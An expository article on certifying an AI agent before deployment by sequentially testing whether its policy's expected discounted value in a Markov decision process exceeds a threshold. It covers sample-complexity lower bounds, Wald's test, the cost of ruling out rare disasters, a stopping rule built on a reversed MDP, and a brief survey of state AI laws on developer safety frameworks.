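# Certifying an AI agent before deployment by testing its policy's value against a threshold

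## What it means to certify an agent's expected performance

Policy testing is a problem in statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that act step by step and collect rewards. A tester has a finished system, a numerical score for its behaviour and a required average score. The tester samples the system until they can decide, with a chosen chance of error, whether its true average is above or below the requirement. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many samples this takes in a standard mathematical model when the sampling plan is fixed in advance. It also gives a test that reaches that number as the tolerated error shrinks towards zero.

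Before releasing a trained AI agent, a developer must decide whether the average score for its behaviour meets a minimum acceptable level. More testing makes a wrong answer less likely, but it takes time and money, and no finite amount eliminates the chance of error. Whether a theorem about policy testing can support the decision depends on exactly what "average", "chance of error" and "sample" mean.

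Ariu and colleagues have more everyday uses in mind, such as recommendation systems and treatment strategies in healthcare. The owner of a recommendation system may know from long experience how well the current algorithm performs, and want to know whether a new one does better. The required average is then the old algorithm's performance. A new kind of agent may have no predecessor, in which case somebody has to choose the required average.

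### States, rewards and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent acting in a system with finitely many states. At each step, the agent picks an action and collects a reward that depends on the state and the action. The system then moves at random to a next state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Anything from the past that still affects rewards or transitions must therefore be part of the state. For a software agent, that would include its memory and the files it has changed.

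A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Much of reinforcement learning is about finding a good policy. Here the policy stays fixed throughout the test, which only assesses how good it is.

The measure of "how good" is the policy's value, the expected discounted sum of its rewards from a given distribution of starting states:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

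Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the transitions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value, and a reward fifty steps ahead for about half a percent. V is also the average total reward when rewards count in full but the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.9, such a run lasts ten steps on average. The choice of γ therefore determines how far ahead rewards still have a sizable effect on the certified value.

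The value threshold, R, is the number that the value must exceed for the agent to pass. A small trick removes it from the mathematics. Subtract (1 − γ)R from the reward at every step. The discounted sum of all these subtractions is

(1 − γ)R × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = R,

so the value falls by exactly R. Asking whether the old value exceeds R is the same as asking whether the new value exceeds zero. Any threshold can become zero in this way, and from here on the threshold is zero.

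In this set-up, the tester knows the rewards and the distribution of starting states, and samples only to learn about the transition probabilities, which are unknown. No number of samples will show whether the rewards capture what the developer cares about.

### An agent that is sometimes in fault

The running example is an agent that is either "in order" or "in fault". It earns a reward of +1 for each step in order and −5.4 for each step in fault. At each step, an agent in order falls into fault with probability 0.05, and an agent in fault recovers with probability 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent starts in order 90% of the time. The policy has only one available action in each state, so only the state needs tracking.

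The rewards look odd because they have been shifted. Suppose the agent originally earned 6.4 points for each step in order and nothing for each step in fault, and the developer required a value of 54 out of a possible 64. Subtracting 0.1 × 54 = 5.4 from every reward changes the rewards to +1 and −5.4 and the threshold to zero.

The value of each state is the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state.

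V(order) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.95 V(order) + 0.05 V(fault)]

V(fault) = −5.4 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(order) + 0.5 V(fault)]

The solution is V(order) ≈ 5.16 and V(fault) ≈ −5.60. Weighting these by the starting distribution gives 0.9 × 5.16 − 0.1 × 5.60 ≈ 4.08, so the agent passes.

If the probability of falling into fault is 0.10 instead of 0.05, the same equations give V(order) = 1 and V(fault) = −9, and the value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. An agent that breaks down slightly more often than one step in ten therefore fails. An agent can also fail by recovering too slowly. If the fault probability stays at 0.05 but the recovery probability drops from 0.5 to 0.23, the value is again exactly zero. The tester, who knows neither probability, has to rule out every combination of the two that would put the agent on the wrong side of the threshold. A confusing model is a set of transition probabilities that would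 reverse the correct answer, and much of the difficulty of policy testing comes from the number and variety of such models.

Before drawing any samples, the tester knows only the range in which the policy's value must lie. According to Ariu and colleagues, the value is highest if every transition leads to the most rewarding state and lowest if every transition leads to the least rewarding one. For this agent, the range is −48.24 to 9.36, so the rewards alone are not enough to determine whether the value meets the threshold.

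An agent that passes can still have very bad episodes, because value is an average. With a value of 4.08, the agent still spends about one step in eleven in fault over the long run. That may be acceptable if "in fault" means a slow reply, but if it means deleting a customer's records, −5.4 was probably the wrong reward to assign.

### What the error probability promises

A tester can fix the number of samples in advance and accept whatever error probability results, or fix the error probability, written δ, and keep sampling until the evidence suffices. The second approach is called fixed confidence. Ariu and colleagues require the test to stop eventually and to give the wrong answer with probability at most δ, whatever the true transition probabilities are, so long as the value is not exactly zero. The expected number of samples before the test stops is its sample complexity.

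The exclusion of zero matters in practice because the test may run for a very long time if the agent's fault probability is very close to the threshold of 0.10. If the probability were exactly 0.10, no amount of data would show on which side of the threshold it lies. A developer who needs an answer by a fixed date generally cannot have this guarantee.

If δ = 0.05, a laboratory that applied the test to a long series of agents would be wrong about at most 5% of them, on average. This guarantee concerns the test procedure, so a pass does not mean that the agent has a 95% probability of clearing the threshold. The agent either clears it or does not, and the guarantee assigns no probability to either outcome.

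How much a certificate should reassure anyone depends on δ and on how good the candidates were to begin with, but the test provides only δ. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 candidate agents truly clear the threshold, and that the test errs as often as δ = 0.05 allows. It passes 19 of the 20 good agents and 49 of the 980 bad ones, so 72% of the 68 certified agents should not have been certified, even though the test met its guarantee. With δ = 0.001, it would pass about one bad agent alongside the 20 good ones.

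To guarantee a probability that this particular agent clears the threshold, a developer would need a prior, meaning a probability assigned to each possible agent before testing. The fixed-confidence approach doesn't use one, which helps when people can't agree on the prior. But it also doesn't tell the developer how likely this agent is to clear the threshold, which would be the most natural basis for deciding whether to release it.

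### Coins, evidence and Wald's test

A coin example shows how fast evidence accumulates. Suppose a coin lands heads 5% of the time, and a tester wants to rule out that it lands heads 10% of the time. After each flip, the tester compares how probable the result was under the two rates. A tail is 0.95/0.90 times as probable under the 5% rate as under the 10% rate, and a head is half as probable. The tester takes the natural logarithm of each ratio so that evidence from separate flips can be added. A tail contributes +0.054 and a head −0.693, so one head cancels about thirteen tails.

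Since the coin really lands heads 5% of the time, the average gain per flip is 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693 ≈ 0.0167. This average is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the true coin to the alternative. For distributions p and q in general,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log[ p(x) / q(x) ],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the two matters: if the true rate is 10% and the alternative 5%, the figure is 0.0207. Nor is it enough to know how far apart the two rates are. Telling a 50% coin from a 55% coin involves the same gap of five percentage points, but each flip yields only 0.0050, less than a third as much evidence. And if the alternative says that heads never occur, the KL divergence is infinite, because a single head refutes it.

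The idea of using the evidence to decide when to stop testing goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. His *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) is the precursor of policy testing for the case with no states. The tester adds up the evidence after each observation, stops with one answer if the total rises above an upper limit or with the other if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald stressed that investigators choose for themselves what risks of a wrong decision they can tolerate. A typical use of the method was deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured articles.

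For the 5% and 10% coins, with an error probability of 5% in each direction, Wald's approximations give limits of about ±2.94. The test takes about 159 flips on average if the true rate is 5%, and about 128 if it is 10%. A test that fixed the number of flips in advance would need roughly 290 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or smaller error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

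A result like this would be desirable for agents, but testing an agent differs from Wald's problem in three ways. First, the agent in the running example has two coins. The tester can flip the fault coin only when the agent is in order, and the recovery coin only when it is in fault. Second, the tester knows neither coin's bias, so there is no single alternative to rule out. Third, the coins affect the verdict jointly, through the policy's value. Ariu and colleagues describe policy testing as a version of the thresholding bandit problem with states added. In the thresholding bandit problem, a tester samples several options with unknown average payoffs to find which exceed a given level. With states added, the tester must also find a way to reach the state where it can flip the coin it needs, a problem that does not arise in Wald's setting.

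### Ways of sampling an agent

The theorem assumes a generative model, which lets the tester choose any state and action and observe a fresh next state, as many times as they want. Each query is independent of the others, as Jamieson explains in the lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*. The tester can put the example agent in the fault state, see whether it recovers, and repeat this.

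With trajectory access, the tester sees only the states the system reaches as it runs, and can't choose a state or return to one. The example agent spends one step in eleven in fault, so collecting 100 flips of the recovery coin takes about 1,100 steps, compared with 100 queries to a generative model. The gap grows as faults become rarer. If the agent fell into fault once in a million steps, the same 100 flips would take around 50 million steps of ordinary running, but still only 100 queries to the generative model.

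In an episode test, the tester repeatedly starts the agent in a state drawn from its usual starting distribution and lets it run to the end. The tester uses only the final score of each run, and treats these scores much as Wald treated a batch of manufactured items. This requires no access to the agent's inner states, but the runs include rare states only as often as the agent enters them.

In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) ranked these forms of access from hardest to easiest. The hardest setting is a single unbroken chain of experience. The ability to reset the system to a state drawn from a fixed distribution makes the problem easier, and a generative model makes it easier still. Kakade called the generative model a much stronger assumption than online access alone, but a much weaker one than complete knowledge of the environment.

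In the late 1990s, Kearns and Singh compared two families of learning algorithms in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*. An algorithm might do badly because it used its data poorly, or because the data came from a part of the system that did not matter. To separate these causes, they assumed a subroutine that returns, in a single call, one random next state for every state and action, which gave every algorithm the same evenly spread data. They proved that for a system with N states, with the accuracy and the error probability held constant, on the order of N log N observed transitions are enough to find a nearly optimal policy. That is far fewer than one would need to estimate all the transition probabilities well.

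Kearns and Singh acknowledged that some states may be very hard for any policy to reach, and that the transitions the subroutine returns will typically not form a possible history of the system. They also outlined how to use ordinary experience instead, gathered under a fixed way of exploring. The number of steps needed then grows with how long the starting state keeps affecting where the system is, and with the rarity of the least visited state-action pair. If some pair never comes up, the bound becomes infinite. They proposed leaving the rarest pairs out of the model, which is sensible for finding a policy that does well in common situations. This is harder to justify when certifying an agent, since the rare states may be the reason for testing it.

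Kakade credits the generative model in its present form to Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, who call it "natural and common" in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (2001). It is both for a researcher who has a computer simulation of the system. The assumption is also attractive in theory because it reduces exploration to choosing which states to sample. The remaining question is purely statistical, and such questions often have sharp answers.

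Those answers may not hold when the tester has weaker access. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an overview, notes that any result for a single trajectory also holds with a generative model, since a tester who can choose any state can also choose to follow the agent from state to state. But a result that holds with a generative model may not hold for a single trajectory. Ariu and colleagues say that extending their analysis to a single trajectory typically takes additional assumptions. If a deployed agent has a memory, uses tools and exchanges messages with people, even starting it twice from the same state may be hard, and how useful the theorem is for certification depends heavily on whether a developer can do so.

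### What developers must show today

No American state law examined here requires anything like a policy test. The numbers in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, serve other purposes. Mayer Brown (2025) lists two that determine who falls under the law: more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and more than $500 million in annual revenue for the "large" developers with the heaviest duties. Those developers must publish a safety framework whose contents include their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" that they themselves use, in the wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Davis Polk describes both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as requiring developers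 to explain their own approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk. Illinois will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI has moved towards safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk and treats as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) is defined by a description of what a model can do, not by an average score. A model reaches it if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A developer who wanted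 to put a policy test into a Californian safety framework would therefore have to choose the rewards, R and δ, and defend all of them.

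## How many samples any correct test needs

Once a developer has chosen the rewards, the threshold and δ, the number of samples the test needs depends on the agent. An agent barely above the threshold takes more samples to certify than one far above it. Ariu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sample complexity of every correct test that samples in fixed proportions.

### The lower bound

Let p stand for the agent's true transition probabilities and q for a confusing model. For each state s and action a, KL(s,a) is the KL divergence from the true next-state distribution to the one under q. The tester fixes in advance the share of samples, ω(s,a), that each pair receives, and the shares add up to 1. Let τ be the number of samples drawn when the test stops. Then, in the limit as δ shrinks to zero,

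E[τ] / log(1/δ) ≥ T*, where 1/T* = min over confusing q of Σ ω(s,a) KL(s,a).

The sum is the average evidence against q per sample. The minimum selects the confusing model against which evidence builds up most slowly. (Strictly, it is an infimum, because a model with value exactly zero is not confusing, but confusing models can come arbitrarily close to one.) T* is the characteristic time, the number of samples needed to gather one unit of evidence against the hardest confusing model.

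The other factor, log(1/δ), is the amount of evidence the test has to collect. It is about 4.6 for δ = 0.01 and 9.2 for δ = 0.0001, so in this theory, making errors a hundred times rarer only doubles the number of samples needed. A narrow margin increases that number much more, as the numbers below show.

The theorem requires that the rewards leave both answers possible. Otherwise, no confusing model exists and the tester needs no samples. It also requires the test to be correct for every set of transition probabilities whose value is not zero. A tester who already knew the recovery probability, for example, could ignore many confusing models and stop sooner.

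### Why no test can do better

The proof uses an approach that goes back to Lai and Robbins in the 1980s. In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) describe it as looking for "the most economical move" of a system's parameters that forces an algorithm to behave completely differently.

An agent that should pass under model p should fail under any confusing model q. A correct test therefore answers "pass" with probability at least 1 − δ under p and at most δ under q. The test follows the same procedure in both cases, so this large difference in probability can only come from the samples.

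The evidence from those samples adds up as it did for the coins in the previous section. Under p, each sample of a pair (s,a) adds KL(s,a) on average, so the expected total when the test stops is the sum over all pairs of E[N(s,a)] × KL(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of samples of that pair. This holds even though the tester uses the data to decide when to stop.

The verdict is a summary of the data, and a summary can't carry more evidence than the data it summarises. A verdict that comes out "pass" with probability 1 − δ under one model and δ under the other carries evidence of at least

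kl(1 − δ, δ) = (1 − 2δ) log[(1 − δ)/δ],

which is the KL divergence between two coins with those biases. It is 4.50 for δ = 0.01. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, packed these steps into a single inequality for a tester choosing among several options with unknown payoffs. Ariu and colleagues use the version with states and actions:

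Σ E[N(s,a)] KL(s,a) ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ).

If each pair receives its planned share of the samples, E[N(s,a)] equals ω(s,a) × E[τ], and dividing gives a lower limit on E[τ] for this particular q. The test must be correct whichever confusing model is true, so the limits for all of these models hold at once, and the q with the smallest sum gives the highest limit. As δ shrinks, kl(1 − δ, δ) approaches log(1/δ), which completes the proof. The argument doesn't depend on how the test processes its data, so a better statistical method cannot avoid the limit.

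### The price of certifying the example agent

Setting the example agent's value to zero in the equations for V(order) and V(fault) gives a straight line:

recovery = 5.4 × fault − 0.04.

Any model with slower recovery than this is a confusing model. Suppose the tester spends half the samples on each state. The hardest confusing model is then the point on the line that minimizes ½ KL for the fault coin plus ½ KL for the recovery coin. Its fault probability is about 0.0955 and its recovery probability about 0.476, compared with the agent's true values of 0.05 and 0.5. Against this model, a sample from the in-order state yields 0.0143 units of evidence and a sample from the fault state yields 0.0012, an average of 0.0077, so T* is about 129. At δ = 0.01, the leading term, T* × log(1/δ), is about 600 transitions.

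The hardest model to rule out fails almost entirely because of a higher fault probability, and slightly because of slower recovery. The two failing models described earlier, in which only one probability changes, are easier to rule out. Evidence against a fault probability of 0.10 builds up about 8% faster, and a recovery probability of 0.23 is so far from the real agent's that the tester could rule it out with a tenth of the samples. Kaufmann and colleagues found the same pattern for two options, where a model that shifts both a little gives a stronger bound than one that shifts only one.

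The result is also consistent with Wald's test. At δ = 0.05, the inequality gives about 343 transitions, about 171 of them flips of the fault coin. Wald's test took 159 flips to tell a 5% coin from a 10% coin. Not knowing the recovery probability adds about a dozen flips of the fault coin and all the flips of the recovery coin.

An even split is convenient but not the best plan. If the tester spends about 77% of the samples in order, T* falls to about 100 and the leading term to about 460. With only 10% in order, T* rises to about 600 and the leading term to about 2,800. Adjusting the proportions as the test learns would not improve much on the best fixed split in this case. Garivier and Kaufmann's version of the bound covers testers that adapt freely, and its limit is the one for the best fixed proportions. The same reasoning gives a floor of T* ≈ 100 here.

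If a tester sampled the two states in the proportions in which the running agent visits them, about ten to one, T* would be about 125, slightly better than with an even split. Being able to choose which states to sample therefore helps little for this agent, because the evidence that matters comes from the state the agent is usually in.

### Close to the threshold

The number of samples a correct test needs changes drastically when the agent gets worse. Throughout the table, the recovery probability is 0.5, the sampling is split evenly, and δ is 0.01.

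| True fault probability | Value | T* | Leading term (transitions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.08 | 129 | 600 |
| 0.08 | 1.56 | 920 | 4,200 |
| 0.09 | 0.77 | 3,800 | 17,600 |
| 0.099 | 0.08 | 393,000 | 1.8 million |

From the first row to the third, the value falls by a factor of 5.3 and the cost rises by a factor of 29, roughly 5.3 squared. From the third row to the fourth, the value falls by a factor of ten and the cost rises about a hundredfold. The reason lies in the shape of the KL divergence. For two coins with nearly equal biases a and b,

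KL ≈ (a − b)² / [2a(1 − a)].

If the hardest confusing model is half as far from the true model, each sample yields a quarter of the evidence, so the test needs about four times as many samples. Garivier and Kaufmann find the same inverse-square law when payoffs follow a normal distribution. If an agent barely exceeds the threshold, a developer might do better to improve it than to pay for the test.

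If the value equals the threshold exactly, T* is infinite. In that case, there are models with positive value and models with negative value arbitrarily close to the true model, and the KL divergence to them is close to zero. By the inequality from the proof, a test that stopped after a finite number of samples on average would have almost the same chance of answering "pass" under all of these models. But a correct test must answer "pass" with probability at least 1 − δ under some of them and at most δ under others.

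For an agent just short of the threshold, the inverse-square law slightly underestimates the number of samples needed. *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates Farrell's 1964 theorem on deciding whether the mean Δ of normally distributed data is positive or negative. For a fixed δ, as Δ shrinks, the expected number of samples grows at least as fast as Δ⁻² log log Δ⁻². Theorem 1 does not show the extra log log factor because it holds the agent fixed and lets δ shrink. The factor hardly matters in practice, since it is only 2.6 for Δ = 0.001.

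A developer can limit the number of samples needed by accepting either verdict when the value is within some tolerance of the threshold. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss a relaxation of this kind, used by Mannor and Tsitsiklis, for choosing among options that may be tied. With a tolerance of 0.77, the example agent would need at most very roughly the 17,600 transitions in the third row, however close its value was to zero. The certificate would then mean that the value is no more than 0.77 below the threshold, which a developer could allow for by setting the threshold a little higher.

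### Worst-case budgets

T* depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a developer can't know beforehand how many samples a test will need.

Worst-case bounds avoid this problem. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, considered a system with N state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that with a generative model, on the order of

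N log(N/δ) / [(1 − γ)³ε²]

transitions are enough to estimate the value of every pair under the best policy to within ε. The tester knows everything in this formula before drawing a single sample. Their difficult cases contain states that the system is very likely to stay in. When γ is close to 1, a small error in the estimated probability of leaving such a state becomes a large error in its value.

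The formula omits an important constant. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives an explicit constant, 37² = 1,369, for a bound of the same form. That bound also covers the value of a fixed policy when each state has only one available action. For the example agent, with two states, a reward range of 6.4 and ε set to the true margin of 4.08, the bound is about 54 million transitions, compared with the instance-dependent figure of 600.

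Some of that gap comes from slack in the proof, since Zurek and Chen did not try to optimise their constants. They correctly describe the worst-case question as resolved "up to constant factors", but the upper and lower constants differ by a factor of nearly 100 million once both refer to the same accuracy. They also report gaps in the 2013 proof that no method can do better, and supply a new proof for sampling plans fixed in advance. These results are a real advance in understanding how the number of samples needed grows with N, γ and ε, but they are close to useless for deciding how many samples to use when certifying a particular agent.

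### What asking only "above or below" saves

Instance-dependent bounds for estimating a value lie between the worst case and the policy test. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, studied the most obvious method, which estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then computes the value as if the estimates were true. When the rewards are known, their error bound has two parts. The first shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples and depends on how much the value varies across possible next states, added up over the states the system goes on to visit. The second shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of samples and depends on the gap between the highest and lowest state values.

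In a three-state example with γ = 0.99, Pananjady and Wainwright's bound requires 100 times fewer samples than the worst-case bound of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, and 10,000 times fewer than older worst-case bounds. They also prove a version that the tester can compute from the data alone and use to decide when an estimate is good enough.

Whether a test needs fewer samples than an estimate of this kind depends on the accuracy the tester asks for. Ariu and colleagues set out the corresponding problem for estimation, in which the tester has to rule out every model whose value differs from the estimate by more than ε. If ε equalled the margin of 4.08, estimation would need as many samples as the test for the example agent, because the same confusing model would determine both numbers. But the tester does not know the margin. Suppose they choose ε = 0.77 so that they can handle the agent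 in the third row of the table. Estimating the value of the better agent, which is 4.08, then takes about 13,000 transitions instead of 600.

Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, use a stricter count that includes only models whose values differ from the true value by at least 2ε, since one estimate can be within ε of two values that are closer together than that. On this count, the minimum for any estimation method that takes half its samples from each state falls to about 3,500 transitions, still about six times as many as the test needs.

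*Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), which mentions certifying software reliability as a use, describes a threshold question as having an "adaptive" ε, meaning that the tester doesn't have to choose the precision in advance. A test can identify a good agent early, so it saves the most samples on agents far from the threshold and none on those close to it. In exchange, the developer doesn't get an accurate estimate of how good the agent is.

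### Disasters that have never happened

So far both coins have been ones that the tester can watch come up both ways. Certification is harder when the worst outcome has never occurred. Suppose the example has a third state, a disaster that ends the run at a cost of C points. The real agent never enters it, but the tester doesn't know that. (The theorem also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. Here that chance can be too small to matter.)

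Consider a confusing model that is identical to the truth except that each step taken in order leads to disaster with probability ε. An uneventful sample is slightly less probable under this model, by a factor of 1 − ε. The evidence per sample is −log(1 − ε), which is almost exactly ε. To collect log(1/δ) units of evidence, the tester needs

log(1/δ) / ε

samples of that state and action. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01 that is about 46,000, without a single disaster among them. Elementary probability gives the same answer. If the risk really were ε, the chance of N clean samples in a row would be about e^(−Nε), and this falls to δ at the same N.

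How small an ε must the tester rule out? That depends on how bad the disaster is. Let L be the value lost when disaster strikes in place of the ordinary next state, let n be the expected discounted number of visits to the state where it can strike, and let m be the agent's margin above the threshold. A disaster probability of ε lowers the agent's value by about γ × n × L × ε. The confusing model crosses the threshold when this loss equals m, so the tester must exclude

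ε = m / (γnL), at a cost of log(1/δ) × γnL / m samples.

The number of samples needed is proportional to L. A disaster ten times as bad can ruin the average at a tenth of the probability, and ruling out a probability a tenth as large takes ten times as many samples. For the example agent, n is about 9.08 visits in order and m is 4.08. With C = 5,000, the critical probability is almost exactly 0.0001, and the tester needs the 46,000 samples mentioned above. With C = 50,000, the tester needs 460,000. By comparison, the fault and recovery coins took 600 transitions in total.

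Halving the margin ε doubles the number of samples needed here, whereas it quadrupled the number for the two coins, because the evidence against a never-observed event grows with ε rather than ε². Pananjady and Wainwright's error bound behaves similarly. Its second part grows in proportion to the gap between the best and worst state values, and they note that this part dominates when extreme rewards occur in states the system rarely visits.

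They also give a remedy, an estimator that divides the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Its error depends on the standard deviation of the next state's value, not on the worst state. This is valuable for estimation but doesn't solve the certification problem, because the true standard deviation depends on the unknown disaster probability. A tester who has seen no disasters can't assume that the standard deviation is small.

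The generative model lets the tester choose which states to sample, and this greatly reduces the number of samples needed if the tester already has a good idea of which states are dangerous. Suppose that disaster can strike only from the fault state. The agent makes less than one discounted visit to that state per run, so a larger ε is tolerable there, and about 4,700 samples of the fault state suffice when C = 5,000. An agent running normally would need about 50,000 steps to visit the fault state that often. If disaster might instead strike from any state, the plan that needs the fewest samples draws from each state in proportion to the agent's own discounted visits. That plan also takes about 50,000 samples, so the tester gains nothing over running the agent.

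### A good average with a bad tail

Suppose the disaster is real, with a probability of 0.00005 per step in order and a penalty of 5,000 points. It lowers the agent's value from 4.08 to about 2.04. This still clears the threshold, so a correct test will pass the agent with probability at least 1 − δ, even though the agent will cause about 400 disasters in every million runs.

The 5,000-point penalty for a disaster may have been too low, and this agent would fail if the penalty were above about 10,000. But the developer then has to choose a number of points that weighs a disaster against ordinary good service, and the number of samples needed to test a safe agent rises in proportion to that penalty. If the penalty were infinite, no finite number of clean samples would be enough.

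Another response is to replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives lower bounds for a family of such measures. As in Theorem 1, the proofs construct two systems with nearly identical transition probabilities but different values, then count the samples a learner needs to tell them apart. The choice of measure changes which differences matter, but it does not make rare transitions easier to observe.

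It is probably simplest to run a second test for the disaster alone. This test gives a reward of −1 for entering the disaster state and 0 for everything else, so the policy's value is minus the probability that a run ends in disaster. The evaluator then only has to decide how often a disaster may happen, not how large its penalty should be. If the limit is once in a million runs, certifying even an agent that never causes a disaster takes about 41 million clean transitions at δ = 0.01.

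## A test that reaches the bound, and its results on small models

Ariu and colleagues' test, Policy Testing with Static Sampling (PTST), reaches the lower bound in the limit of small δ. Its sampling proportions are fixed in advance, so the difficulty is in deciding when to stop sampling.

After t samples, the tester has N(s,a) observations of each state-action pair and an estimate p̂ of the transition probabilities, which is just the observed frequencies. The estimate gives a provisional verdict. The tester then considers every confusing model q, which here means every model that would reverse the provisional verdict, and computes the evidence against it:

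Σ N(s,a) KL(s,a),

where the KL divergence runs from p̂ to q. The test stops when this sum is at least β for every confusing model. The number β is the stopping level, and it rises slowly as samples come in.

If the provisional verdict is wrong, the true model is one of the confusing models, so the test can stop only if the evidence against the true model has reached β. Ariu and colleagues set β high enough that the probability of that evidence ever reaching it is at most δ.

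### Why the rule is hard to compute

To apply the rule, the tester has to find the confusing model with the least evidence against it. Ariu and colleagues show with a three-state example that the confusing models need not form a convex set, meaning that a mixture of two of them may not be a confusing model. Without convexity, a search that keeps moving to models with less evidence against them may stop before it reaches the one with the least.

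The agent has one action in each state, is equally likely to start in any state, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its reward is −0.88 in state 1 and 0.12 in states 2 and 3. Once in state 3, it stays there.

| Model | From state 1 | From state 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | always to 2 | always stays | 0.87 |
| Second | to 2 or 3, half each | always to 1 | 0.14 |
| Average of the two | to 2 (75%) or 3 (25%) | to 1 or stays, half each | −0.15 |

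An agent that never visited state 1 would have a value of 1.2, and each visit to state 1 lowers that value by one point, discounted. In the first model, an agent that leaves state 1 never returns. In the second, it returns half the time. In the average model, state 2 is no longer a safe place to stay, because the agent has an even chance of leaving at each step and will eventually leave. State 1 leads to state 2 three times out of four, so the agent returns to state 1 with probability 0.75, more often than in either original model.

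If the average model is the true one, the agent should fail. The first two models are then both confusing, but their average is not. A downhill search among the confusing models may settle on one that is harder to rule out than its neighbours but not the hardest overall. The tester would then overestimate the evidence and stop too early, so the error probability could exceed δ.

The agent that is sometimes in fault doesn't have this problem, because a straight line separates its passing models from its failing ones. The same is true of any system with two states, so the problem first appears in systems with three.

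### Exchanging the objective and the constraint

Ariu and colleagues get round the problem by exchanging what the tester minimises and what the tester holds fixed. The original task is to find, among all models with the wrong verdict, the one with the least evidence against it. The new task starts from all models that the evidence has not yet ruled out, which are those with

Σ ω(s,a) KL(s,a) ≤ β/t,

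where ω(s,a) is the share of samples that each pair has received. Among these, the tester looks for the model with the lowest value (or the highest, if the provisional verdict is "fail"). If even that model gives the same verdict as the estimate, the test can stop. The right-hand side is a KL budget, which limits how far a model may depart from the estimate. The models within the budget form a convex set.

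For the running example, suppose that the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, that each state receives half the samples, and that δ = 0.01. After 1,000 transitions, the lowest value within the budget is about −2.8, so the test continues. The value crosses zero after about 2,700 transitions, and the test stops. After 5,000 transitions, it would be about 1.1.

Proposition 2 shows that the two tasks are equivalent. The least evidence needed to reach a given value and the lowest value within a given budget are inverse functions of each other. This can fail for other problems. For example, a model might have a value of exactly zero that no small change to the model can lower, while some distant model has a negative value. A budget just large enough to include the first model would bring the lowest value down to zero, but the nearest model with a negative value would still be far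 outside the budget. The proof therefore has to show that the value has no such local minimum.

### The reversed decision process

To show this, Ariu and colleagues treat the new task as a decision problem of its own. In what they call the reversed MDP, the policy and the transition probabilities swap roles:

- A state of the reversed MDP is a pair (s,a) from the original.
- An action is the choice of the next state s′.
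- A policy is a set of transition probabilities q.
- After the choice of s′, the agent's fixed policy π picks the next action a′ at random, and the process moves to the pair (s′,a′).

The rewards stay the same, so the value does too. Finding the transition probabilities with the lowest value is now the same as finding the worst policy in an MDP. Researchers have studied such problems for decades, though usually to find the best policy. Bhandari and Russo have proved that in a finite MDP, a policy is optimal if no small change can improve it. This rules out the local minima that would break Proposition 2.

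The reversed MDP also gives a formula for how the value changes with each transition probability:

∂V/∂q(s′|s,a) = n(s,a) × [r(s,a) + γV(s′)],

where n(s,a) is the expected discounted number of visits to the pair. Moving probability from a good next state to a bad one lowers the value in proportion to how often the agent visits the pair and how much the two next states differ in value. In the running example, raising the fault probability from 0.050 to 0.051 lowers the value by about 0.09.

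With this formula, the tester can use projected gradient descent. They change all the transition probabilities slightly in the direction that lowers the value fastest. If the result exceeds the KL budget, they replace it with the nearest model within the budget. Then they repeat these steps.

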